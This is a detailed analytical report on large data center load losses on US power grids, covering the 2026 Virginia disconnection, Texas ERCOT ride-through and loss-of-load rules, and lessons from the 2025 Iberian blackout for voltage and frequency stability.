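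The estimate describes the grid at two particular moments and could differ under other conditions. The load disconnected over many seconds, so governors were already cutting generator output while frequency was still rising. An instantaneous loss would have pushed frequency higher. The response also depends on which generators are running. Savalia points out in Power Magazine that a generator already at its minimum output cannot go lower. This is more likely to be a problem on a mild spring night than on a July morning with 100,000 MW of demand in PJM alone.

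With those reservations, the estimate is that the eastern grid's frequency would rise by roughly 0.16 to 0.20 Hz if every data center in the Loudoun and Prince William clusters disconnected at full load. That is less than half the rise needed to reach 60.5 Hz, the rough level at which generators may start to disconnect, mainly because the eastern grid is so large. Voltage has no comparable margin. It depends on conditions around the data centers and had apparently already caused some of them to disconnect.

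### Recovery

PJM quickly ordered power plants to reduce output. Its control error returned to within the permitted limit in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the NERC standard allows. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million sensors in homes and other buildings, independently measured a similar recovery. Its network detected the first disturbance at 7:56:09, the same second as in Dominion's timeline. The strongest effects lasted about two minutes, and frequency took close to ten minutes to recover fully.

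The data centers' owners moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, compared with hours in July 2024 and 90 seconds or less in June 2025. Backup generators usually run for at least about half an hour once started, so many sites had probably started theirs. The settings that Dominion and its customers changed after the February 2025 event may have helped the load return sooner, although Dominion does not say which sites had the new settings.

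Smolaks (2026), in the Uptime Institute analysis *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes*, warns that demand can jump sharply when data centers reconnect, because they recharge their batteries. If the 3,869 MW came back evenly over half an hour, demand would rise by about 130 MW a minute, which power plants could follow. If most of it came back within a minute or two, operators would face a sudden shortage of power, having just told generators to cut their output. PJM and Dominion reported no trouble when the load returned.

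### "No significant reliability impacts" and flickering lights

PJM wrote that the grid had no significant reliability impacts, but did have a high imbalance and large swings in voltage and frequency. The record supports both claims. Nobody reported a power outage, frequency stayed well below a dangerous level, and PJM met the standard 21 minutes before the deadline.

Outside observers described the disconnection more dramatically. Smolaks called it a near miss that "threatened to destabilize the largest grid region in the US". The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that such fluctuations could cause cascading disturbances and eventually blackouts. The second wave partly supports that warning, since the grid's reaction to one loss apparently caused another. But neither source shows how close the grid came to a third wave or to losing a generator.

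Breakers isolated the fault in milliseconds, but rebalancing generation and load took about ten minutes. Some of the alarm rests on a misleading comparison between these two steps. In *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026), a Reuters report from the day of the event, Ting's chief executive, Bob Marshall, said that operators routinely correct disturbances in milliseconds, whereas this one took about ten minutes. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), by the chief engineer of Texas's regional reliability body, says that recovery still took longer than normal because the change in power flow was so large.

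Reports of flickering lights also became exaggerated as they were repeated. McLaughlin reported a voltage disturbance that could be felt from Washington, D.C., to Chicago, but the only customers Marshall mentioned were in Northern Virginia, where people noticed flickering lights and noises from air conditioners and refrigerators. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* then described power flickering in homes from Washington to Chicago because of "a data center disconnecting". Dozens of data centers disconnected, and Ting's data do not support flickering over that distance. The large dips and rises in voltage were mostly in Northern Virginia and neighboring Maryland. Farther west, the sensors picked up only small rises that households were unlikely to notice. Ting's estimate that the event affected 238 million people likewise counts everyone on a grid where its sensors could measure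 the disturbance, a broad definition of "affected" that benefits the company because it sells monitoring.

Much of the flickering would have happened even if every data center had stayed connected, because the six voltage dips came from the short circuit and the attempts to reconnect the line. The data centers' disconnection then raised the voltage, which may explain some of the noises from appliances.

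### Whether the data centers are "too sensitive"

At the August 6 meeting, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the breakers had cleared the fault normally and that the data centers should not have disconnected. Bernabeu said they were "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like". Dominion's head of utilities, Ed Baine, similarly told investors that the company typically expects data centers to ride through such momentary faults, according to Baxtel, a data center news and listings site.

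This complaint is compatible with PJM's statement that the grid was not significantly harmed, since operators can want to avoid a larger loss even if the grid absorbed this one. Bernabeu compared the problem to an earlier one with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

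Savalia had blamed the 2024 loss on poor coordination rather than over-sensitive equipment, and the 2026 evidence lends that argument some support. The data centers experienced six dips, although "a normally cleared fault" suggests only one, and the dips had the same spacing as those that locked out 1,260 MW in 2024. PJM's exports rose around the third and fourth dips rather than the first. If controls that count dips were again responsible, either side could have reduced the loss by changing its settings, and both had had NERC's findings for 18 months.

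Excessive sensitivity probably explains more of the second wave. If high voltage caused it, those sites disconnected because their upper voltage limits were too low, or their delays too short, for conditions that capacitor banks and reactors corrected within minutes. The proper limit still depends on how high the voltage rose at each site and what the equipment there could tolerate, and neither PJM nor Dominion has given those figures.

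### The investigation and the share of AI

Dominion said it would complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026, but apparently had not published one by early December. The company announced the analysis alongside its findings on the broken connection, so it may cover only why the cable came loose. PJM and Dominion said they were still jointly reviewing why dozens of data centers disconnected, which is the more important question for the grid. PJM also said it was considering tougher connection requirements.

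NERC does not appear to have published an incident review either. On July 30, only eight days after the event, it posted a draft white paper with general recommendations for how large loads should behave during disturbances. A review like NERC's of the July 2024 event could show how many megawatts disconnected on each voltage dip, how many disconnected because of high voltage, and whether sites with Dominion's revised settings did better than the rest.

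The share of the lost load that was running AI is unknown. PJM and Dominion refer only to data centers, without naming the sites or separating AI from cloud computing and storage. The locations don't show which sites were running AI, because both clusters contain many kinds of data center. Headlines that describe the event as an AI problem are therefore not supported by the available evidence. The known trigger, as in 2024, was a fault on the grid.

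## Load losses in Texas and the state's ride-through rule

When Virginia's data centers dropped about 3,800 MW of load in July 2026, frequency on the eastern grid rose by less than 0.1 Hz. Frequency on the Texas grid has risen more than twice as much after a loss less than half that size. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that customers in West Texas dropped about 1,560 MW of load at 3:50 a.m. on December 7, 2022. Frequency climbed to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover. The July 2024 disconnection in Virginia was almost the same size, but frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz. If both grids started at 60 Hz, frequency rose nearly five times as much in Texas for each megawatt lost.

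The main reason is that Texas has fewer spinning generators to absorb the surplus. In ERCOT's *Status Update Evaluation of Voltage Ride Through Requirement* (2026), the generators store about 201 gigawatt-seconds of energy in the base case and 174 in a low-inertia case. If 3,200 MW of load suddenly disconnected and nothing else responded, frequency would rise in the first second by about 0.48 Hz in the base case and 0.55 Hz in the low-inertia case.

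### The recorded events

The December 2022 event is good evidence of how the Texas grid reacts to a large loss of load, although most of the lost load was not computing. A circuit breaker failed, so a short circuit lasted 19 cycles (about a third of a second) instead of the usual three or four. Hundreds of customers reduced their draw. Oil and gas sites accounted for about 420 MW of the reduction, and ten large sites with computing-type electronics accounted for 162 MW.

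Gravois, an ERCOT engineer, then searched for cases from November 2023 onward in which large new loads fell by more than 100 MW during a fault. He found 24 by January 2025, and as far as ERCOT knew, every load involved was a cryptocurrency mine. In at least four cases, the fault took out the line that served the mines. In most of the others, the mines still had a working line and dropped load anyway. Four examples show how much the response varied:

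| Date and area | Phases in the fault | Voltage at the mines (per unit) | Draw before | Load lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 29, 2024, Central Texas | one | about 0.56 | 826 MW | 186 MW (22%) |
| May 1, 2024, Far West Texas | one | 0.87 at most of the mines, averaged over three phases | 290 MW | 190 MW (65%) |
| May 22, 2024, Central Texas | three | 0.54 at most of the mines | 643 MW | 432 MW (67%) |
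| January 29, 2025, West Texas | one | 0.60 to 0.68 | 712 MW | 332 MW (47%) |

The two Central Texas events involved the same four mines and nearly the same voltage, but the share of load lost tripled when the fault involved all three phases. One mine lost its supply entirely in May, but this explains only a small part of the difference. A one-phase fault leaves the other two phases close to normal, and recordings at several mines show that most of the lost load was on the faulted phase. Three mines in Far West Texas, however, repeatedly dropped all their load after one-phase faults. Gravois suspects that equipment ERCOT could not see and planners had not modeled disconnected these sites when their phases became unbalanced.

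The largest of these losses was 432 MW, far smaller than those in the Virginia events. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), a three-phase fault at certain points on the 345,000-volt network could have caused a loss of 1,500 to 2,500 MW of load in West Texas if every site there had been running at its approved maximum. No such fault had happened recently, so the losses may have been small partly because of luck.

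Utility Dive reports that by July 2026, ERCOT had counted 28 load losses of at least 100 MW since the start of 2023. ERCOT attributes them to "large computational loads", which include both cryptocurrency mines and data centers. RTO Insider's *NERC Report Discusses Crypto Ride-through in Texas* (2026) describes a NERC review of the Texas events through September 2025, which also concerns mines. These events are therefore strong evidence that computing equipment is sensitive to voltage dips, but they don't show how AI data centers in Texas behave.

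When load disappears behind a group of transmission lines, the power it was using flows out over those lines and can overload them. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* explains that ERCOT has already lowered some limits on these flows to prepare for such losses, which means holding back generators behind the lines.

### How much load Texas can lose at once

ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026), dated June 23, sets the limit for a sudden loss of load at 3,200 MW, above which frequency could become unstable. That figure comes from a December 2025 study. ERCOT first proposed a planning limit of 1,000 MW in November 2024, and its *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025) used 2,600 MW.

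ERCOT based its first analysis on actual grid conditions at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024. It chose that moment because power plants had unusually little room to reduce their output, while inertia was moderate. Batteries provided 582 MW of that room. Low inertia usually coincides with plenty of wind and solar power, which can cut output when frequency rises, so low inertia alone was not the worst case. ERCOT added no newer power plants and assumed that none of the lost load came back. It later extended the analysis to more recent conditions, which may be why the limit rose.

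The June comments give the limit only in megawatts, but the December 2022 event allows a rough conversion to frequency. If frequency rose in the same proportion to the lost load, a loss of 3,200 MW would raise it to about 60.5 Hz, roughly the level at which some generators in the Western Interconnection begin to disconnect. The actual response would depend on which plants and batteries were running.

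Three campuses of 1,000 MW each would nearly reach the limit if they disconnected together. If the 2,670 MW campus that Joulent and Chevron plan in West Texas joined the grid, its disconnection alone would reach five-sixths of the limit. Henry's *Large Load Update* counts 80 proposed projects in Texas of more than 1,000 MW each, though many may never be built.

*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) describes an existing Texas rule under which a single grid failure may not cut off more than 1,000 MW at a newly connecting project. The rule covers load that loses its line, but a voltage dip can still reach several campuses whose lines are intact.

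In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) simulated three-phase faults at 147 points on the grid, with about 20,000 MW of large loads. Four groups of sites could each drop between 5,438 and 5,957 MW after one normally cleared fault. The groups' approved capacities total about 25,000 MW, more than all the large loads in the study, so the groups must overlap and their losses should not be added together. By the population estimate used earlier, 5,000 MW is about four times Boston's peak demand, although the Miami Herald compared losses of this size to the consumption of a city such as Boston.

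The simulation assumed that every site was drawing its full approved power. None of the four groups was drawing 3,200 MW yet, so the danger had not arisen. If a group approaches that level, ERCOT may restrict its consumption, according to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026).

ERCOT also looked for ways to make the grid more tolerant of sudden load losses. It tested large voltage-support devices, which helped in some cases but made almost no difference in others, "even with absurd amounts of added devices". Paying power plants and batteries to cut output quickly when load disappeared would have raised the limit only slightly. ERCOT has therefore pursued the two remaining options together, making data centers stay connected and limiting the total load at sites that won't.

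The second option is PGRR 122, a planning rule. Under ERCOT's June draft, planners would have to keep the load lost in any one of a list of standard failures below 3,200 MW, counting load that customers' own equipment disconnects. If no transmission project costing less than $200 million solved the problem, ERCOT could limit how much new load connects or order sites to reduce consumption.

In its *PGRR Comments* (2026), the utility Oncor objected to making 3,200 MW a permanent number and to counting load that returns automatically after a momentary dip. ERCOT amended the text again in October. Its main stakeholder committee backed the proposal on November 18, 2026, with a board vote still to come, according to ERCOT's tracking page, *Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (2024).

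### What NOGRR 282 requires

ERCOT submitted its ride-through rule, NOGRR 282 (Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request 282), on November 14, 2025. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) defines the sites the rule covers as those with a peak demand of at least 75 MW, at least half of it from computing. Data centers and cryptocurrency mines qualify.

The final text, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), sets a minimum time that a site must stay connected at each voltage, measured where it receives power from the grid:

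| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | none |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | no time limit |
| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.35 to below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds |

For dips below 0.70 per unit, these times are much longer than the 0.02 seconds the ITIC curve allows. Sites must also stay connected indefinitely while frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if it falls as low as 57.5 Hz or rises as high as 63 Hz.

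The fault in the earlier modeling example lowers voltage to 0.70 per unit for 0.05 seconds. A 300 MW data center must ride through this fault because the rule requires it to stay connected at that voltage for half a second. It may reduce its draw in proportion to the voltage, to 210 MW. If its equipment can't limit the reduction to that level and it completes its connection agreements by January 1, 2028, it may reduce its draw further while staying connected. In either case, it must return to at least 270 MW, or 90 percent of its earlier draw, within two seconds of voltage rising above 0.90 per unit.

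A site that instead moves its load to batteries has less time. It must start returning the load to the grid within a quarter of a second of the voltage's recovery and reach 270 MW within half a second. If a failed breaker, for example, had extended the dip to 0.6 seconds, the site could have disconnected.

Suppose four such sites moved their combined load of 1,200 MW to batteries while the Texas grid had 201 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. If nothing else responded, frequency would rise by about 0.09 Hz in half a second and 0.36 Hz in two seconds.

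ERCOT also studied how far voltage should fall before sites may briefly stop drawing power. In its *Status Update Evaluation of Voltage Ride Through Requirement* (2025), 7,251 MW of load paused during one severe fault if sites could stop below 0.80 per unit, compared with 3,100 MW if the threshold was 0.50. This helps explain why sites that complete their agreements after January 1, 2028 must keep drawing power at voltages down to 0.50 per unit, unless they use the fast battery transfer.

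One clause addresses the lockouts in Virginia by barring sites from switching to backup power solely because they have counted a certain number of dips, if the rule requires them to ride through each one. If equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the counter must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The Virginia faults of 2024 and 2026 each caused six dips in about 82 seconds, so a counter set to this minimum would not have disconnected the load.

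The Texas rule is less strict about high voltage. Until January 1, 2028, a site may disconnect if voltage stays above 1.08 per unit for five seconds and its equipment needs the protection. PJM blamed high voltage for the second wave of disconnections in July 2026, and this exception could allow a similar feedback loop in Texas.

### How the rule changed

ERCOT revised its proposal several times after comments from data center companies, mines and utilities. The main differences between the draft that Gravois presented in February 2026 and the approved text are:

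| Provision | February draft | Approved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage above 1.10, up to 1.20 per unit | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Dips that require only 0.15 seconds | below 0.20 per unit | below 0.35 per unit |
| Highest current during a dip | 125% of normal maximum | 150%, for up to 0.5 seconds |
| Cooling equipment | no exception | may disconnect below 0.35 per unit |
| Controls that count dips | banned where ride-through applies | allowed if unavoidable, with the six-dip minimum |
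| Highest frequency for ride-through | 61.8 Hz | 63 Hz |

Most of the changes made the rule easier to meet, but the higher frequency limit made it harder. The higher limit is useful on a grid where a loss of load raises frequency, because it keeps the remaining sites from disconnecting in response.

The proposal passed ERCOT's main stakeholder committee on April 29 with two votes against, both from industrial customers, and four abstentions. ERCOT's board backed it unanimously on June 2. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved it unanimously on July 9, and it took effect on August 1, 2026.

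A site that breaks the rule faces no immediate penalty. It has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 to carry it out, so it could fail to ride through another fault for the same reason nearly a year later. ERCOT can order a site off the grid sooner if it poses an imminent risk.

### Existing sites

The rule exempts sites that were operating, or had ERCOT's approval to start, by November 14, 2025. It also exempts some projects that had signed agreements and paid for their connections by then. A site loses its exemption if it later expands beyond a set threshold.

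Huang writes that most existing sites and most of those planned for the near term are exempt from the rule. It will therefore do little at first about the loads most likely to disconnect. Cheng found that none of the loads in the four large groups met the rule's voltage requirements. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) warns that exempt sites may have to cut consumption at times to protect the grid, so an exemption could still be expensive.

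ERCOT's committee has also backed a follow-up rule, PGRR 144, on computer models for large loads. The rule includes a new review of changes to existing computing sites that could affect their ride-through, according to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026).

### Objections from data centers and mines

The dispute over existing sites was mainly about the cutoff date. The Data Center Coalition, the trade group that had explained the Virginia lockouts to NERC, first asked for January 1, 2027 and then for June 30, 2026. The power company Vistra proposed July 10, 2026. Vistra and others also argued that the rule was unlawfully retroactive. ERCOT denied this in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of April 24 and kept the November 2025 date. A later date would have exempted more of the sites now under construction, where equipment is usually easier to change than it is after a site opens.

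The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents mining companies, told the commission that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt and were unproven at the necessary scale. At that rate, batteries for a 300 MW site would cost more than $480 million. But the rule doesn't require batteries, and most existing mines are exempt, so the figure is closer to an upper estimate for a new site than a typical cost. ERCOT replied that modern power equipment could meet the thresholds, which it had set after meeting developers and UPS manufacturers.

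The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March 12 opposed "rapid implementation" without more engineering work. The coalition wanted the voltage requirements to cover only computing equipment, or 70 percent of a site's load, because cooling motors respond differently to voltage dips. ERCOT responded in its own *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March 27, and the approved rule exempts cooling only in the deepest dips. The rule is a compromise, but a site whose cooling stops may still have to shut down its computers.

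Mining companies also objected that the rule singles them out. The early record gave them some support, since one industrial plant on the coast caused eight of the 13 load losses that Gravois identified between 2020 and 2023. ERCOT says the plant has since improved its equipment and that ordinary industrial loads usually ride through normal faults. It plans separate rules for other sensitive loads.

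The coalition and Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large industrial customers, raised the broadest objection. They argued that state law lets ERCOT regulate companies in the wholesale power market but not customers who only buy electricity. Floyd Walker, a lawyer on the commission's staff, replied that ERCOT did not need an explicit law because the commission could delegate its own authority. The industrial group moved to intervene on July 8, and the commission approved the rule the next day.

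Henry reports that a NERC draft proposes using the Texas rule as a baseline for the rest of the country, but little evidence exists yet of how the rule works in practice. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, wrote in November that the first sites built to the standard were about to start, and that this proved firm rules need not slow development. Cooper runs ON.energy, which develops power infrastructure and stands to gain from such rules. Sites that have not yet started can show that developers are willing to build to the standard, but recordings from real faults are needed to tell whether the equipment meets it.

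## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as a test of the blackout warnings

No recorded data center disconnection has caused a blackout, so the warnings can only be tested against a blackout that began in another way. The closest match is the one on April 28, 2025, which cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load, which took 16 hours to restore, and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which took 12 hours.

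Data centers did not cause this blackout, and they are not among the causes listed in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The comparison is useful because the Spanish cascade spread through high voltage, which PJM also blamed for the second wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026.

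### How the grid collapsed

Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. After noon, two oscillations appeared, a local one at 0.63 Hz and one between regions at 0.21 Hz. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Spanish and French operators damped them by switching on extra lines, reducing the flow between the two countries and fixing the power on a direct-current link. But the lines then carried less power and so supplied more reactive power, which raised the voltage.

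Shunt reactors could have absorbed the surplus, but operators had switched some of them off when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and switching them back on manually took time. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

Most power plants did little to control voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants generally ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output regardless of voltage. When a plant halved its output, it also halved the reactive power it absorbed, which pushed voltage up. According to EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute that briefed ERCOT on the blackout, Spain had for many years required these plants to be able to control voltage but had never used that capability. Some conventional plants also missed their reactive power targets. They had to meet the targets only 75 percent of the time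 and faced no penalty for falling short.

Spain also allowed its 400,000-volt network to operate at up to 435,000 volts (1.09 per unit), compared with 420,000 in Portugal. The Spanish limit was close to the voltage at which generators disconnect, and ENTSO-E lists this small gap as one of the causes of the blackout.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving wind and solar plants in Granada disconnected on high voltage | 355 MW |
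| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell and Iberian generators lost synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stopped exporting to France | |

Other losses, which Gouverneur estimates at 525 MW, brought the total to about 2,500 MW by 12:33:18. Many of the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

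The voltage on the transmission grid was 417,900 volts when the Granada transformer disconnected, well within the Spanish limit. Voltage can be higher inside a plant's network than where the plant connects to the grid. The investigators also found that many plants' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. In October 2025 the investigators still did not know why the Badajoz plants had disconnected, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

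Once frequency fell, automatic equipment cut off pumps and other customers, the standard defense against a shortage of generation. This did not work, because cutting off customers also reduces the power flowing through the lines, which raises the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces this effect in a simulation of a similar grid. As load is shed, voltage at the power plants climbs to 1.31 per unit, and the ten remaining renewable plants disconnect along with most of the conventional ones. When a grid's voltage is already too high, a data center that switches to backup power raises it further, just as cutting off a customer does.

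The collapse happened too fast for the high voltage to count as a violation under the European incident classification system, which requires it to last 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage stayed above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in gruizlegal's blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, concluded that a series of circumstances had far exceeded the usual planning rule, which requires a grid to survive any single failure. This is accurate but incomplete, because the grid already had manually operated reactors, unused voltage controls and a narrow voltage margin before the first plant disconnected.

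### High voltage

A similar cascade in the US could start with a short circuit that causes data centers to switch to backup power, which raises the voltage and drives more of them off the grid. According to PJM, the July 2026 event went this far. For the cascade to continue, power plants would also have to disconnect because of high voltage. Those plants would stop absorbing reactive power, so voltage would rise again, and the grid would be losing generation as well as load. If the lost generation exceeded the lost load, frequency would fall. At 59.5 Hz, automatic equipment would begin to disconnect customers, which would raise the voltage further.

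Spain lost about 2,500 MW of generation before its grid separated from the rest of Europe, whereas Virginia lost about 3,800 MW of load and recovered. The risk of a blackout therefore depends less on the number of megawatts lost than on the reactive power available nearby and the voltages at which equipment disconnects.

Virginia was better protected in both respects. Neither PJM nor Dominion reported that any generator disconnected, and nearby power plants and automatic capacitor switching helped bring the voltage down. But Dominion's two reactors came on about three and four minutes after the fault. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of the lines to France, and only automatic equipment would act in time against a cascade that fast.

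This path has no single threshold. The Texas rule lets new computing sites disconnect after voltage stays above 1.10 per unit for one second, while owners elsewhere choose their own limits. In the simulation of a Spanish-style collapse, the cascade needed both a surplus of reactive power and the loss of plants that were absorbing it. Without high-voltage protection at the large plants, none of them disconnected, although small solar installations still did. A US grid would be most exposed when its lines are lightly loaded and few plants that can control voltage are running.

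NERC's guideline on large loads suggests two further defenses. Grid companies can install fast devices that absorb reactive power automatically, or they can limit how much power data centers in an area may draw.

### High frequency

Losing load also raises frequency, and generators disconnect if it goes too high. According to NERC, a generator's protection must let it run indefinitely below 60.5 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection and below 60.6 Hz in the others. Above those frequencies, generators may disconnect after a delay, which is three minutes just above 60.6 Hz in the West. ERCOT aims to stay below 60.4 Hz because some Texas generators cannot withstand 60.6 Hz.

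At first these disconnections help, since they remove surplus generation. They cause a shortage only if too many plants disconnect together. Suppose a grid loses 10,000 MW of load and governors cut generation by 4,000 MW, which leaves a surplus of 6,000 MW. If plants producing 8,000 MW then disconnect at the same frequency, the grid is 2,000 MW short. The remaining generators, which had been cutting output, would have to raise it before frequency fell to 59.5 Hz.

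The main defense is to stop the rise in frequency early. Governors and batteries can do this only if running plants have room to reduce output, which NERC calls "legroom". NERC therefore advises operators to calculate the largest load loss that one fault could cause and hold reserves for it, as they already do for the loss of their largest generator. It also wants planners to study hours when both inertia and downward reserves are low, because an hour with only one of these problems may look safe.

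### Oscillations and loss of synchronism

The blackout warning in Bloomberg's article was about oscillations. In principle, a load swing at one of the grid's natural frequencies could cause an oscillation that grows until generators in two regions lose synchronism. Protective relays would then disconnect the lines between the regions, leaving a region that had been importing power with too little.

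The oscillations in Spain contributed to the blackout indirectly. Operators had damped them before the cascade began, but the measures they used raised the voltage, and generators lost synchronism only after plants had disconnected on high voltage. AI training could contribute to a US blackout in the same way. If a training job set off an oscillation between regions, operators might reduce power flows and switch on extra lines. If a fault then occurred near a cluster of data centers, the grid would have less room for voltage to rise. No such sequence is on record in the US, but it would not require the oscillation to grow until it broke up the grid.

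Some utilities limit the size of the swings. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Southern Company, which serves much of the Southeast, caps swings in each 0.1 Hz step at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. The 10 to 15 MW swing recorded in Dominion's territory would be at or above Southern Company's limit if most of it fell within one step. NERC suggests that operators ask data centers to postpone work that causes swings whenever damping on the grid is low.

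Generators can also lose synchronism when a nearby load disconnects. The turbine keeps pushing as hard as before, so the generator speeds up and moves ahead of the others. If it gets too far ahead, it can't fall back into step and has to disconnect. NERC considers this most likely where a data center and a power plant share a site with weak links to the rest of the grid, because those links can't carry all of the plant's output. In a simulation in NERC's guideline, several generators lose synchronism after a data center disconnects and quickly returns.

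Shamseldein and colleagues describe how the trouble could spread from there. The relays that protect transmission lines can respond to a large power swing as if it were a short circuit and disconnect healthy lines, which forces more power onto the others. Owners can prevent this by setting relays to distinguish power swings from short circuits.

### Load that returns too fast

When gigawatts of load come back at once, the effect on frequency is the same as losing that much generation. In the first few seconds after a disconnection, power plants are still producing for the missing load, so a quick return usually restores the balance. Ten minutes later, operators may have shut plants down, and NERC warns that they may then have too little generation ready to meet the returning load.

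*Frequency Response for Load Loss in the Western Interconnection* (Willis, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that losing 1,000 MW of generation lowers the western grid's frequency by 0.1 Hz. By that rule, the sudden return of 5,000 MW of demand would lower frequency from 60 to 59.5 Hz, where automatic equipment begins to cut off customers. The rule may overstate the drop. In a disturbance in Wyoming in November, WECC (2026), the reliability body for the western grid, measured a response of more than 2,440 MW per 0.1 Hz, twice what its standard requires. At that rate, the same return would lower frequency by only about 0.2 Hz. If the eastern grid responds to a shortage about as strongly as it did to the surplus in July 2026, it would take a return of 15,000 MW or more to lower its frequency to 59.5 Hz.

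A smaller return of demand could do damage locally by lowering the voltage. *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026) simulates ten data centers on a standard test grid with 39 connection points. After a fault, one data center disconnects and then gradually returns. Its returning demand lowers the voltage across the network, which causes a more sensitive data center to disconnect. The simulation shows that this sequence is possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely it is, because the test grid is small and the data centers' settings are randomly varied.

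NERC advises grid companies to decide in advance how fast load may come back and in what order large sites reconnect.

### How much load the western and eastern grids can lose

Willis, a risk engineer at WECC, simulated the sudden loss of large loads on the western grid during a spring hour with low demand.

| Load lost | Highest frequency | Generation that disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 60.065 Hz | 72 MW |
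| 2,000 MW | 60.127 Hz | 147 MW |
| 3,000 MW | 60.188 Hz | 160 MW |
| 4,000 MW | 60.234 Hz | 309 MW |
| 5,000 MW | 60.286 Hz | 413 MW |

Even the largest loss of load raised frequency less than half of the way from 60 Hz to 60.6 Hz. If frequency kept rising in proportion to the loss, it would reach 60.6 Hz at about 10,500 MW. But some generation disconnected in every case, including 72 MW at a frequency barely above normal. Either a few plants have much tighter settings than the standard calls for, or their computer models are wrong. The amounts are small, and the disconnections reduced the surplus generation instead of causing a shortage.

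Willis compared these simulations with real events. In July and August 2025, faults on 230,000-volt lines in the West cut demand three times, by 1,347 to 1,467 MW, and each loss raised frequency by about 0.08 Hz. A simulation of the largest loss predicted a rise of 0.075 Hz, against a measured peak of 60.0845 Hz, so the model was roughly right but slightly underestimated the rise. Willis does not attribute these losses to data centers. They amounted to about 40 percent of demand in the affected area, but the grid as a whole absorbed them.

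The study is preliminary and covers only frequency. That is an important gap because the blackout in Spain showed that voltage problems can bring down a grid before frequency problems do.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable limit for the eastern grid. The July 2024 and July 2026 events in Virginia suggest that it takes 3,000 to 5,000 MW of lost load to raise eastern frequency by 0.1 Hz. At that rate, a loss of 15,000 to 25,000 MW would raise frequency to the 60.5 Hz limit. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates to roughly four or more times the size of the largest event, and because both events happened on summer days with many generators running.

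A loss of that size seems implausible today but may soon become plausible. *Modeling and Simulation of Data Center Loads in PJM System Stability Assessment* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning case for one PJM zone in which data centers account for about 15,000 MW of the 31,000 MW of demand. Demand in Dominion's zone has never exceeded 25,200 MW, so the case probably represents a future year. If every data center in that zone disconnected at once, the loss would reach the bottom of the estimated range. A single fault is unlikely to disconnect them all unless high voltage causes the disconnections to spread from one cluster to the next.

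### Whether the margin will last

The evidence so far supports the view that US grids have plenty of margin. PJM recovered from its largest disconnection well within the permitted time, frequency rose less than a fifth of the way to 60.5 Hz, and no customer outage is on record. Henry, of the Texas reliability body, credits existing control systems with bringing conditions back to normal. But after the 2024 event, NERC warned that the risk "could quickly increase", the American Public Power Association reported.

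The largest loss in Virginia grew from about 1,500 MW in July 2024 to about 3,800 MW two years later. At that pace, it would reach 15,000 MW in about three more years. Two events are too few to establish a trend, and owners could change their settings well before then. Still, ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements* (2026) predicts that such disturbances will become more frequent and more serious.

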